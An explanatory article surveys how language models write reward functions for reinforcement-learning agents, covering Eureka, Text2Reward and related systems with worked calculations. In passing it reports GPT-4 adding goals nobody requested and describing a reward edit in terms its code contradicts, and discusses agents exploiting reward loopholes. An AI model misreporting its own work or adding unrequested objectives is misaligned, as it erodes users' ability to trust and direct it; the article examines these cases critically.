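# Language models writing reward functions for reinforcement-learning agents

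## Rewards, policies and the problem of writing a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. As the agent acts, code called the reward function gives each step a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to maximise the total score. Traditionally, a human engineer wrote the reward function. Since 2023, several research groups have used large language models to write it from a description of the task in ordinary language.

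*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete example. The robot is the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered hand in a physics simulator, and the task description is one sentence, "To make the shadow hand spin the object to a target orientation". GPT-4 received that sentence and the part of the simulator's source code that lists the available measurements, and wrote a reward function of about a dozen lines of Python. The function computes the gap between the object's rotation and the target rotation on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives a reward of e^(−20 × gap) at each step, which is 1 for a perfect match and almost 0 for a poor one. The learning algorithm trained a simulated hand on this reward, and at its best the hand reached an average of 9.29 targets in a row.

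GPT-4 then received a log of that run and wrote a second version, about twenty lines long, with a new penalty for turning the object too fast. Nobody had asked for slow turning, but GPT-4 gave "stable spinning" as the reason. The penalty doesn't work as GPT-4 described it. It starts above a speed of 5 and equals e^(−10 × (speed − 5)), so it falls from close to 1 just past the threshold to below 0.0001 at a speed of 6, and a hand that turns the object very fast receives almost no penalty. The score still rose to 10.43, but each of the two scores comes from a single training run, and a difference of that size could be luck.

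### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and responds with an action. For the Shadow Hand, the observed state is a list of 211 numbers and the action is a list of 20. Training produces the policy, which is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. After each action, the simulator moves to a new state, the reward function returns a number, and the cycle repeats. A recorded sequence of these steps is called a rollout, or trajectory.

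Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the return of a rollout as the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps late keeps about 37% of its value. At γ = 0.5, one that arrives just ten steps late keeps about a thousandth. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, so a small reward repeated indefinitely can outweigh a large one received once.

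Because both the environment and the policy can involve chance, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many rollouts. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A policy that arrives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Each of the three returns looks sensible on its own, but whoever chose them has implicitly ranked crashing on one trip in ten above not driving, a trade-off few people would accept.

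### Sparse and dense rewards

The most faithful reward for a task is often the simplest one, 1 for success and 0 for everything else. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observes that practitioners seldom use such sparse rewards because algorithms have difficulty learning from them. An untrained agent acts mostly at random. If random actions never open a door or stack a block, every rollout returns zero and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one to another. When a rollout does succeed, the algorithm still has to determine which of several hundred actions led to the success. A dense reward gives a signal at most steps, for instance by increasing as the gripper nears the door handle. Adding intermediate rewards like this is called reward shaping. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but the forms that engineers improvise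 usually lack this guarantee.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) shows the benefit of shaping with a small experiment. An agent moves around a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, but it cannot eat while thirsty. After it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. The agent's success is the number of steps it spends without hunger, so drinking helps only by allowing the agent to eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

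The obvious reward function, which gave a positive reward for each step without hunger and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one in the search gave large rewards for steps without hunger, a penalty of 0.05 for steps when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, and a penalty of only 0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Thirst therefore added 0.04 to the penalty for a hungry step. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalised thirst, but the useful range was narrow. When the reward for relieving thirst was too high, the agent avoided thirst but ate too little. The best reward function for learning a task can therefore differ from the measure of success in that task, and a small change in its values can spoil it.

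### The reward design problem

Singh and colleagues turned this observation into a definition. Their setup has a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could use, a range of environments it might face, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history in an environment. The optimal reward function is the one in the set that leads to the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble F.

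Ma and colleagues adapt a later statement of the same problem, which has four parts: a world model M (the states, the actions, and how actions change states), a space of reward functions, a learning algorithm A_M that takes a reward function and returns a policy trained on it, and the fitness function F. The task is to find the reward function R for which

F(A_M(R))

is as large as possible. In their version every part is code, the input is a string of text l that specifies the task, and the output is the reward function as a program. One detail has changed along the way. Singh and colleagues scored the agent's whole lifetime, early fumbling included, whereas F here scores a policy that training has produced.

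The formula does not contain l, the sentence that the person typed. That sentence guides what the writer proposes, but the quantity to maximise depends only on F. If the sentence and F conflict, a successful search will find a reward that scores well on F rather than one that matches the sentence. In the Shadow Hand case, F came with the benchmark and counts consecutive targets reached within a tolerance of 0.1.

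How good a reward function is also depends on the learning algorithm used with it. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on a version of the food-and-water grid. They ranked the functions by how well agents performed with γ = 0.99 and again with γ = 0.8, and found almost no relation between the two rankings (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Changing the algorithm had similar effects. One reward function led to a cumulative score of 232,055 under one standard algorithm and 107 under another, so the second never learned the task.

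### Five things to keep apart

Suppose someone wants a household robot to clear the table.

| | Who supplies it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | The person, largely unspoken | Dishes in the kitchen and unbroken, leftovers kept, no plate taken from someone still eating |
| Task description | The person, in words | "Clear the table after dinner" |
| Reward function | The language model | A payment for each object that no longer touches the table, and a little for moving the gripper towards the next one |
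| Fitness function F | Often the designer of the test | The share of the tabletop that a camera sees as bare after ten minutes |
| Trained policy | The learning algorithm | Carries plates to the kitchen, leaves the wine glasses |

The description already omits the leftovers and the slow eater, which a human helper would take into account without thinking. The writer must then turn "clear" into something the simulator can measure, and the chosen measure gives the same reward for a plate on the floor as for one in the sink. F would not detect the broken plates either, because the camera does not show the floor. F measures area, while the reward function counts objects, so a robot that removes ten forks but leaves the big serving dish scores well on the reward and badly on F. The reward for removing a glass is the same as for any other object, but the robot kept failing to grip the glasses during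 training, so it never received that reward.

The last of these gaps can work in the person's favour. As written, the first Shadow Hand reward function gives the most reward for a useless behaviour. Each success brings a new target, so a hand that stopped the object just outside the tolerance and held it there could collect over 98% of the maximum reward at every step while scoring zero on F. The hand did not learn to do this. In the training log, the reward stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 after the first few hundred rounds, while the count of consecutive successes climbed from 0.83 to 8.83. The policy was mediocre at maximising the reward but did the task the benchmark was meant to test. This can't be relied on in general, since a stronger learning algorithm might have found the behaviour with the higher reward.

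### Why people hand the job over

Writing rewards by hand is slow, and people are not very good at it. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Twenty of the 24 (83%) reported sub-optimal behaviour after training, and seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal, but the question was about behaviour after training. The 89% appears to be a share of all the answers ticked, and each person could tick several.

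Booth and colleagues also gave 30 participants an hour to train an agent for the food-and-water grid, with a free choice of reward function and algorithm. The participants counted as experts because they had done research or coursework in reinforcement learning, though seven were advanced undergraduates. In 53% of cases the submitted reward failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least some placements of food and water, an agent that maximised it perfectly would not eat as much as possible. Although any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain sparse reward, 97% of participants shaped theirs.

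The most common mistake was to rate each situation by how good it seemed and forget that rewards accumulate. One participant reasoned that not being thirsty is good, and gave the agent 0.3 for every step it spent hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Most participants (83%) rated situations this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

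Writing a reward is also difficult because the work is divided. Muslimani and colleagues describe real projects as a collaboration between a domain expert, who knows what the task requires but cannot write a reward, and a practitioner, who can write one but has to learn from the expert what matters. A language model that turns plain sentences into working code takes over the practitioner's part. The reported results make this attractive, with Eureka's rewards outperforming expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The expert still has to explain what matters, possibly without any clarifying questions from the model.

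### Writing the reward or scoring the behaviour

A language model can also supply rewards without writing code. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, had GPT-3 judge the agent's behaviour. Their prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (as a few examples or a short phrase), a text version of what the agent just did, and a question asking whether this behaviour meets the objective. A small hand-written program converts the model's yes or no into 1 or 0, which the learning algorithm uses as the reward.

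The method suits objectives that are hard to express as formulas. In one test task, a negotiation game, the user might want a "versatile" negotiator, but it is hard to specify in code how to measure versatility. In a simpler game, where the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of money, GPT-3 needed only one labelled example with a short explanation to apply the user's preference accurately. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32% on average. Across the tasks, agents trained on the model's outputs matched the user's objective 35% more accurately on average than agents trained on the baseline rewards. In a pilot with ten people, users rated agents trained on their own objective as better aligned with it than agents trained on a different one.

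Cost was a constraint even in these small games. For the money-splitting game, Kwon and colleagues put 50 proposals to GPT-3 in batches, stored the answers, and trained on the stored labels. A robot hand that needs a reward at every step of a long simulation would require far more labels, whereas reward code runs inside the simulator with no further calls to the model. A person can also read the code before training starts, and could have spotted the Shadow Hand's fading speed penalty there. Ma and colleagues object to bare scores because they offer nothing to interpret or revise. But the code must define the reward for every situation in advance. A model that judged the table-clearing robot from a description of each attempt could give a low score for the plates on the floor, provided the description mentioned them.

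## Turning a task description into reward code

The simplest way to get a reward function from a language model is to ask for it once and train on it without revision, as with the Shadow Hand's first reward function. How much the model has to specify depends on what engineers have prepared.

### Filling in a form

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the writer little freedom. Their system calls GPT-4 twice. In the first call, GPT-4 expands the user's instruction into a description of the motion by completing a form. The form for a four-legged robot has blanks for the height and tilt of the torso, the direction it faces and its speed, plus optional lines for each foot. GPT-4 has instructions to use its best judgement wherever it isn't sure of a value. In the second call, it translates the completed form into calls to functions that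 the engineers wrote in advance. These functions set the terms of a reward with a fixed shape:

R = −(w₁·n(r₁) + w₂·n(r₂) + …)

Each r is the gap between a measured quantity and its target, such as the torso's height minus the desired height. The function n turns this gap into a nonnegative penalty, and w is the penalty's weight. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when every quantity is on target. GPT-4 picks the terms and targets. The engineers chose the default weights, such as 1.0 for the torso's height and 0.1 for its sideways roll. GPT-4 can change a weight only by setting it to zero.

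For "Open the drawer", GPT-4 produced two terms, one for bringing the palm close to the drawer handle and one for opening the drawer fully. The first term matches the blank at the start of the form for the object that the palm should approach, where the drawer handle is one of the choices. When Yu and colleagues removed the form and had GPT-4 write the function calls directly, GPT-4 often left that term out. Moving the hand then had no effect on the reward until the hand happened to shift the drawer.

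Even with the form, GPT-4 can add details the user didn't request. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the user tells the robot that it is late afternoon and asks it to head towards the sunset. GPT-4 correctly inferred that the robot should face west, but it also set a forward speed of 0.5 metres per second and a gait in which diagonally opposite feet step together twice a second. The test only required the robot to face west, although "head towards" can also mean to walk.

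This system uses model predictive control instead of training a policy. A planner searches for a short sequence of actions with a high total reward, the robot starts to carry it out, and the planner immediately plans again. The user sees the result at once and can correct it. On 17 simulated tasks, with ten reward programs per task and 50 runs of each program, the system handled about 90% of the tasks. A baseline in which GPT-4 called ready-made movements, such as walking or closing the hand, handled about 50%.

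On a real robot arm, the engineers had to add a penalty by hand to favour slow, steady motion, because the planner had produced movements too violent for the hardware. A user who asks the robot to move an apple is unlikely to ask for this kind of motion, and the language model had no function for specifying it.

Yu and Xia (2023) explain in *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, a blog post about the system, that they relied on ready-made terms because language models still had trouble writing a correct reward from scratch. A user would have had to understand the code to correct the errors. However, engineers must write a new template for each type of robot body, and the language model can't express a reward that changes over time.

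### Writing the whole function

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes the entire reward function in ordinary Python instead of using ready-made terms. A standard learning algorithm then trains a policy on that function.

The prompt describes the robot and the format of its actions, then lists what a reward for handling objects usually contains: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's current and goal states, and a penalty on the robot's actions. Two optional entries cover extra constraints on the object or the robot. The prompt describes these as often implied by the instruction, which lets the language model add constraints the person didn't state.

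The next part is a summary of the environment, written as a set of Python classes. A cube, for example, has a position, a velocity and a function that checks whether it is still. The robot has joint positions, joint speeds and a function that checks whether it has grasped a given object. Short comments explain each entry. Experts who know the simulator write this summary, and they can reuse it across tasks. Xie and colleagues prefer this format to a plain list because it is more compact and because language models' training data includes a lot of similar code.

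The summary also limits what the reward can measure. The one printed for the ManiSkill2 simulator includes positions, velocities and grasps but no contact forces. If someone asked the robot to handle an object gently, the reward code would have to approximate gentleness using speed or the size of the robot's actions.

After the summary, the prompt gives helper functions, mostly for computing rotations, and a tip that dividing the reward into stages can make training more stable, followed by the task description. GPT-4 has to explain what the task means, step by step, before it writes a function with a prescribed name that returns a single number. Some newer prompts give less guidance. The system prompt in *MLREF* (2026) asks for a reward function that will help the agent learn the task and that uses "useful variables from the environment", but it doesn't list typical components.

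The task descriptions in *Text2Reward* are more precise than most people's requests. The one for opening a cabinet drawer states that the task is finished when the drawer's "qpos", the simulator's variable for joint position, exceeds a target. The one for stacking cubes specifies that the top cube must be still and not held by the gripper. These descriptions already express part of the objective in quantities that the simulator measures, so the tests don't show how well the language model handles a casual instruction.

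The prompt can also include a worked example. Xie and colleagues keep a library of earlier task descriptions paired with reward functions that are known to work. A separate language model converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then retrieves the pair whose description is closest to the new one, excluding the expert's solution to the new task. The researchers call generation with this single example "few-shot" and generation without an example "zero-shot".

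### Checking that the code runs

Before training, the system runs the new function. If Python reports an error, the system sends the message back to GPT-4, which corrects the code. The cycle repeats until the function runs without an error. According to Xie and colleagues, this step reduces the share of faulty functions from about 10% to nearly zero.

They also examined 200 functions written without this repair, half of them with an example in the prompt. Of the functions written with an example, 90% ran correctly, compared with 87% of those written without one. The most common error was using an attribute of one class on an object of another (4% with an example, 6% without). Less often, GPT-4 invented an attribute, made a mistake in syntax or array dimensions, or imported the wrong package.

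These checks can't detect a function that runs but rewards the wrong thing. One published zero-shot reward for the cabinet drawer gives the robot 1 point for every step in which the drawer is still. The robot gets this point from the start, without touching the closed drawer. Opening the drawer by a plausible 30 cm raises the reward by only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 per step, and the robot loses the whole point at any step in which the drawer counts as moving. The published zero-shot reward for the cabinet door is the same function, including a comment that mentions a drawer. Yet Xie and colleagues report that zero-shot rewards did better than few-shot ones on the door, so the bonus apparently did not stop the policy from learning to open it.

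Once the code runs, it becomes the simulator's reward function and stays fixed throughout training. Training took about half an hour per task in one simulator and up to ten hours in the other. A separate success test, supplied with each benchmark, then serves as F and measures how often the policy completes the task.

### How well the rewards worked

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 17 manipulation tasks, such as closing a window, turning on a tap and pushing a swivel chair. On 13 of them, policies trained on the generated rewards matched or beat policies trained on the expert-written rewards that came with the simulators, in both final success and learning speed. On four tasks, the generated rewards were better on at least one of these measures. The researchers tuned the learning algorithm until the expert rewards did as well as possible and used the same settings for the generated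 ones, so if anything the comparison favours the expert rewards.

The worked example usually helped. Zero-shot generation produced no reward that could teach a two-armed robot to push the chair, but a few-shot reward taught it reliably. The zero-shot reward did better on the tap, partly because it let the robot turn the handle with one side of the gripper.

For walking and jumping robots, the researchers invented six behaviours that had no expert rewards. They watched 100 rollouts of each trained policy and agreed on which ones had succeeded.

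| Robot | Behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Move forward | 100% |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99% |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100% |
| Ant (four legs) | Move forward | 94% |
| Ant | Lie down | 98% |
| Ant | Wave a leg | 95% |

These figures are less informative than the manipulation results, because the people who built the system also decided what counted as success. "Lie down" doesn't specify which way up the robot should be, and Xie and colleagues use it elsewhere as their example of an ambiguous instruction that a user can clarify after watching the robot. The back flip is a stranger case, because the published reward increases with the speed of the foot joint in either direction and penalises backward travel. It has no term for the direction of the flip, so if the policy did flip backwards every time, the word "back" in the task description can't have been the reason.

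Xie and colleagues also moved two policies from the simulator to a real Franka Panda arm, one for picking up a cube and one for stacking two cubes. A camera system estimated the positions that the simulator had supplied. The videos show the arm completing both tasks, but the researchers give no success rate.

Rewards written in one pass work less well on longer tasks. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used *Text2Reward* as a baseline, reusing its published reward functions where they existed and generating the rest with GPT-4o. On two of the harder tasks, lifting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the baselines succeeded less than 15% of the time. The paper's own method, which also needs only one response from the language model, succeeded almost every time.

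### A reward function line by line

One of the published zero-shot functions from *Text2Reward* is short enough to examine in full. The task description is "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters." At each step, the function adds up five terms, with distances in metres:

| Part | Contribution to the reward | What the writer chose |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | −0.4 × distance from gripper to cube | A penalty that grows in proportion to distance |
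| Grasp | +0.2 while the gripper holds the cube | A yes-or-no test with an angle limit of 30° |
| Lift | −0.4 × gap between the cube's height and 0.2 | The height of the cube's centre as the measure |
| Hold | +0.1 × height above 0.2, once the cube gets there | A threshold and an extra bonus |
| Effort | −0.01 × size of the action | A mild preference for small movements |

The person specified the cube, the lifting and the figure of 0.2. GPT-4 supplied everything else, including a preference for small movements that the prompt had suggested.

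The effect of a weight depends on the range of the quantity it multiplies. Grasping the cube improves the reward more than lifting it does, even though grasping has a weight of 0.2 and lifting 0.4. The cube's centre starts 0.02 m above the table, so raising it to 0.2 m improves the reward by only 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072 per step, while grasping improves it by 0.2. Ignoring effort, a robot that grips the cube and never lifts it receives 0.128 per step, or 64% of the maximum.

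The target height is wrong too. To lift the cube *by* 0.2 m, the robot has to raise the cube's centre to 0.22 m, which is the height the expert-written function requires for success. GPT-4's function is highest at 0.20 m. Above that, the reward falls because the lift penalty grows by 0.4 per metre while the hold bonus grows by only 0.1. A policy that maximised this reward would stop 2 cm short and fail the expert's test. But lifting the cube the last 2 cm lowers the reward by only 0.006 per step, so an imprecise policy might pass by accident.

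The function adds its terms together at every step, even though comments in the code label four of them as stages. The few-shot version for the same task does have stages, and it rewards lifting only after the robot has grasped the cube. It gives a fixed reward of 5 for success, while the other terms together can't exceed 3. Its reward for approaching the cube is 1 − tanh(5 × distance), which is about 0.01 at half a metre, 0.54 at 10 cm and 1 on contact, so most of the increase happens close to the cube. It also requires the robot's joints to be almost still before it counts the lift as a success, a condition that isn't in the task description.

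Stages matter more as tasks get harder. Xie and colleagues removed every "if" and "else" from six expert-written rewards, which left plain sums like those in *Language to Rewards*. Policies trained on the simplified rewards did about as well as those trained on zero-shot rewards at lifting a cube, moving a cube and turning on a tap, but failed at the three harder tasks.

### Who sets the weights

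The weights are the part of the code that the task description constrains least. Suppose the writer responds to "open the drawer" with

reward = 10 × opening − w × force

where the opening is in metres and the force in newtons. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| | Opening | Force | Reward if w = 0.01 | Reward if w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | 0.30 m | 40 | 3.0 − 0.4 = **2.6** | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 |
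| Behaviour B | 0.25 m | 10 | 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4 | 2.5 − 0.5 = **2.0** |

Training favours yanking the drawer open at the lower weight, and opening it a little less far but much more softly at the higher one. The preference switches at w = 1/60, or about 0.017, and "open the drawer" doesn't indicate whether the person would want a weight above or below that. Adding "gently" would suggest a higher weight but wouldn't determine it, since the force that suits a jammed toolbox could ruin an antique desk.

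Published rewards differ by far more than this. In *Text2Reward*, both versions of the drawer reward penalise the size of the robot's actions. The zero-shot version multiplies the penalty by 0.2 and the few-shot version by 0.000001, a factor of 200,000 for the same task description. The expert-written drawer reward has no such penalty.

The tiny weight probably came from the worked example, because the expert's function for pushing a chair uses exactly the same weight. The cube tasks show the pattern more clearly. The few-shot reward for lifting a cube gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, the same values as the expert's function for moving a cube to a goal position. The few-shot reward for moving a cube gives 2.25 and 0.25, the same values as the expert's function for lifting one. Xie and colleagues suggest that the changed weights in the second case show a language model tuning them, but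 GPT-4 seems to have copied them from the lifting task. So some weights that look like the model's own choices were chosen by an engineer for a different task.

Researchers gave the weights more attention in later systems. *ERFSL* (2026) describes a method in which the writer creates one reward component for each of the user's requirements and tests the components separately. The writer then searches for weights, starting from five sets that put all components on the same scale. This would prevent the problem in the cube-lifting reward, where the grasping term outweighed the lifting term. But putting two requirements on the same scale is also a decision about how much each one matters. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5 to build rewards as weighted sums of terms for each subtask. They note that a humanoid robot that has to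 push a package may learn to throw it if the reward depends mainly on the package reaching its target.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the influence of the weights in a different way. Their writer produces a function Φ that estimates how far the task has progressed in any state s, and the reward at each step is

γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) + a bonus on success

Over a long rollout, the discounted Φ terms cancel because each state's progress is added at one step and subtracted at the next. Only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same for every policy. Progress can therefore guide the agent while it learns, but the best policy is the same as with the success bonus alone, even if the writer estimated progress badly. When the researchers instead rewarded the agent with Φ itself at each step, success rose at first and then fell, even as the total reward kept increasing.

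Because of this guarantee, the success test has to specify what the person wants. If the test for the drawer checks only how far it has opened, force will not affect which policy is best. Including force in Φ would not change this, because it would cancel along with the rest of Φ.

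## Eureka: improving reward code by search

A reward written in one pass depends on the writer's first guess being good, so Eureka, the system behind the Shadow Hand example, uses that guess as the starting point for a search. GPT-4 writes many candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each. GPT-4 then revises the candidate whose policy scored highest on the fitness function F.

### The algorithm

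For each task, Ma and colleagues run the following procedure:

1. A script copies the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations, without any existing reward code. GPT-4 receives this code, the task description and general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards, each in a separate response to the same prompt.
3. The system trains one policy on each candidate that runs without an error.
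4. It scores every policy with F and selects the candidate with the highest score.
5. It returns that candidate to GPT-4 with its reward reflection, a log of how training went, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the system has tested five rounds of candidates. The result is the candidate with the highest score from any round.
7. The whole search starts again from the beginning, for a total of five searches per task.

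The source code has the same role as the class summary in *Text2Reward*, but no expert has to prepare it. For a humanoid robot, the code shows how the simulator computes the torso's position, its velocity and the angle to a target, and GPT-4 can use any of these in the reward. The prompt contains no template, worked example or task-specific hint. It gives only generic advice, such as passing a term through an exponential to keep it within a fixed range.

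Writing 16 candidates at a time also protects the search against faulty code. If half of all candidates crashed, the chance of all 16 in a round crashing would be 1 in 65,536. In the tests, every first round contained at least one candidate that ran.

GPT-4 receives only the winner of the latest round and its log. The next round builds on that winner even if it is worse than the previous one, although the system keeps the better candidate as its provisional result. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of search can settle too early on a mediocre design. The RF-Agent system stores every candidate in a tree, so the language model can go back to an older branch.

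### What the search costs

Eureka runs five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates. That makes up to 400 training runs per task, or 11,600 over 29 tasks. According to Ma and colleagues, each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so one task could occupy the machine for up to five days. This is practical only because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on GPUs and can make policy learning up to a thousand times faster.

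Each candidate reward gets only one training run during the search, so a mediocre one can win a round by luck. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* that such systems also train policies on near-duplicate candidates and ones that could never work. Their method compares the candidates' terms and discards repetitive versions before any training. It also uses a numerical optimiser to set the terms' weights, because language models are worse at tuning numbers than at proposing terms.

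The person has to supply a fitness function F that a program can compute hundreds of times without human help. This is easy when the goal is for the agent to run fast, but hard when the goal is for it to run naturally.

### Reward reflection

F measures how well a policy did, but not which part of the reward helped. The prompt therefore requires each reward function to return its individual terms as well as their total. During training, the system records every term at about ten points, along with F and episode length. GPT-4 receives these numbers as plain text with some rules of thumb. Under these rules, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that barely changes, and shrink any term that is much larger than the rest.

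Ma and colleagues illustrate the resulting edits with a reward for turning an object in the hand. The first version adds a rotation term to a distance term. Later versions change it in three ways:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed constant | e^(−20 × rotation gap) | e^(−30 × rotation gap) |
| Changed formula | Distance from the nearest fingertip to the object | e^(−10 × that distance) |
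| New term | None | A penalty when the object turns faster than 0.5 |

The new constant lowers the rotation term from 0.14 to 0.05 at a rotation gap of 0.1, so the hand has to come closer to the target to get much reward. The new formula corrects a mistake in the first version, which, as printed, adds the raw distance to the reward and so rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. After the edit, the distance term is 1 at contact and 0.37 at 10 cm. The new penalty shrinks at higher speeds, like the one in the Shadow Hand log. The final version also weights the three terms at 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2.

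In one log, GPT-4 uses the numbers to revise the reward for a humanoid robot that had to run as fast as possible. The reward was e^(speed) + e^(torso height). During training, the speed term climbed from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the height term had little effect. It divided speed by 5 and height by 10 inside the exponentials, which brought the two terms closer together, and added a penalty for large actions to save energy. The robot's score on F, its forward speed, rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

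The diagnosis may still have been wrong. A value of 3.27 corresponds to a torso height of about 1.2 m, so the term may have been flat because the robot was upright from the start. Saving energy also seems an odd goal to add, since the task was only to run as fast as possible.

In another case, GPT-4's explanation contradicts its code. Ma and colleagues gave the system an expert's reward for throwing an object from one hand to the other, in place of GPT-4's first attempt. With d for the object's distance from its goal and r for its rotation error, the expert's reward was

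e^(−10d − 0.2r)

GPT-4 saw in the log that r had hardly changed. It announced that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part alone. Its new formula amounts to

e^(−12.5d − 0.1r)

which halves the sensitivity to rotation and increases the sensitivity to distance. Success nevertheless rose from 33% to 64%. The likely reason is that F for this task checks only whether the object is within 0.03 of its goal and ignores rotation. The system selected the edit for its score, and the score did not depend on whether GPT-4 had described the edit correctly.

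### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks with ten robot bodies. Nine tasks come with Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole on a cart to running on two legs. The other 20 require a pair of Shadow Hands to do things like stack blocks, open a bottle or pour from a kettle. The researchers who built the tasks also wrote a dense reward for each, which serves as the expert reward.

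To grade a reward, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on it. They measured F at ten points during each training run, kept the highest of the ten values, and averaged the five results. Because F has different units in different tasks, they converted the results to a human-normalized score:

(Eureka − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the result of using F itself as the reward. A score of 0 means Eureka's reward was no better than F alone, and a score of 1 means it matched the expert's. If F alone leads to a result of 2, the expert's reward to 6 and Eureka's to 8, the score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5.

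Eureka's rewards matched or beat the expert rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 out of 29, or 83%. The paper's headline claim is that Eureka outperforms experts on 83% of tasks, so that figure appears to include the ties.

The other headline figure is an average normalized improvement of 52%, which corresponds to a mean score of 1.52. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit matters because a few scores are very high. One Eureka reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98, and without the limit, a single task at that level would raise the average over 29 tasks by 0.31. The lower limit hides any task where Eureka did worse than F alone.

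On the two-handed tasks, *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average raw success rates of 55.3% for Eureka, 45.9% for the expert rewards and 10.4% for F alone.

Eureka also beat the form-filling method from *Language to Rewards*. Ma and colleagues built that method's ready-made terms from parts of the expert rewards where they could, which should have helped it. It still did worse than Eureka's first round, when both methods had written 16 candidates per search. It performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on tasks with many joints.

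### How much the search adds

On average, the first-round rewards were worse than the expert ones, and Eureka overtook the experts only after revision. More first attempts might have produced the same gain, so Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32. Two rounds did better on both sets of tasks, so revising once helped more than making 16 extra first attempts. The comparison doesn't show whether five rounds would beat 80 first attempts.

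The Eureka paper measured the value of reward reflection by running the search with a shorter log that contained only F. The average normalized score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. The shorter log still showed GPT-4 whether a policy was improving, so the loss comes from hiding the separate reward terms. This comparison averaged over the five searches instead of taking the best one, which better reflects the loss in a typical search.

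With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, Eureka's scores dropped but still equalled or exceeded the expert level on most Isaac tasks. In a separate test in another simulator, MuJoCo, a humanoid trained with Eureka's reward had a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward.

Evidence from outside the Eureka paper is less clear that search is essential. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards* reports that *Text2Reward*, which has no automatic search, scored slightly higher than Eureka on both sets of tasks, with 56.9% on the two-handed ones. The difference is small, but if search gave a decisive advantage, Eureka should have had a clear lead.

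### Pen spinning

All 29 tasks came with expert rewards. As a harder test, Ma and colleagues had a simulated Shadow Hand spin a pen repeatedly between its fingers. They broke each spin into a fixed sequence of target orientations. When the pen comes close enough to one target, the simulator switches to the next, and a full pass through the sequence counts as one cycle.

Eureka trained a policy to spin a pen using a curriculum, in which the policy learned an easier task first. Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the policy learned that skill. Training then continued with the same reward, but with the targets in the order needed for a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy that had only practised random orientations couldn't complete one cycle, and neither could a policy trained on the spinning sequence from scratch.

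GPT-4 wrote the reward, but the researchers chose the two-stage curriculum and the sequence of targets that defines a spin. All three policies used Eureka's reward, so the comparison shows that the curriculum was necessary. Ma and colleagues present pen spinning as too hard for manual reward design, but the comparison doesn't test whether an expert's reward would have failed under the same curriculum.

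### Rewards unlike the expert's

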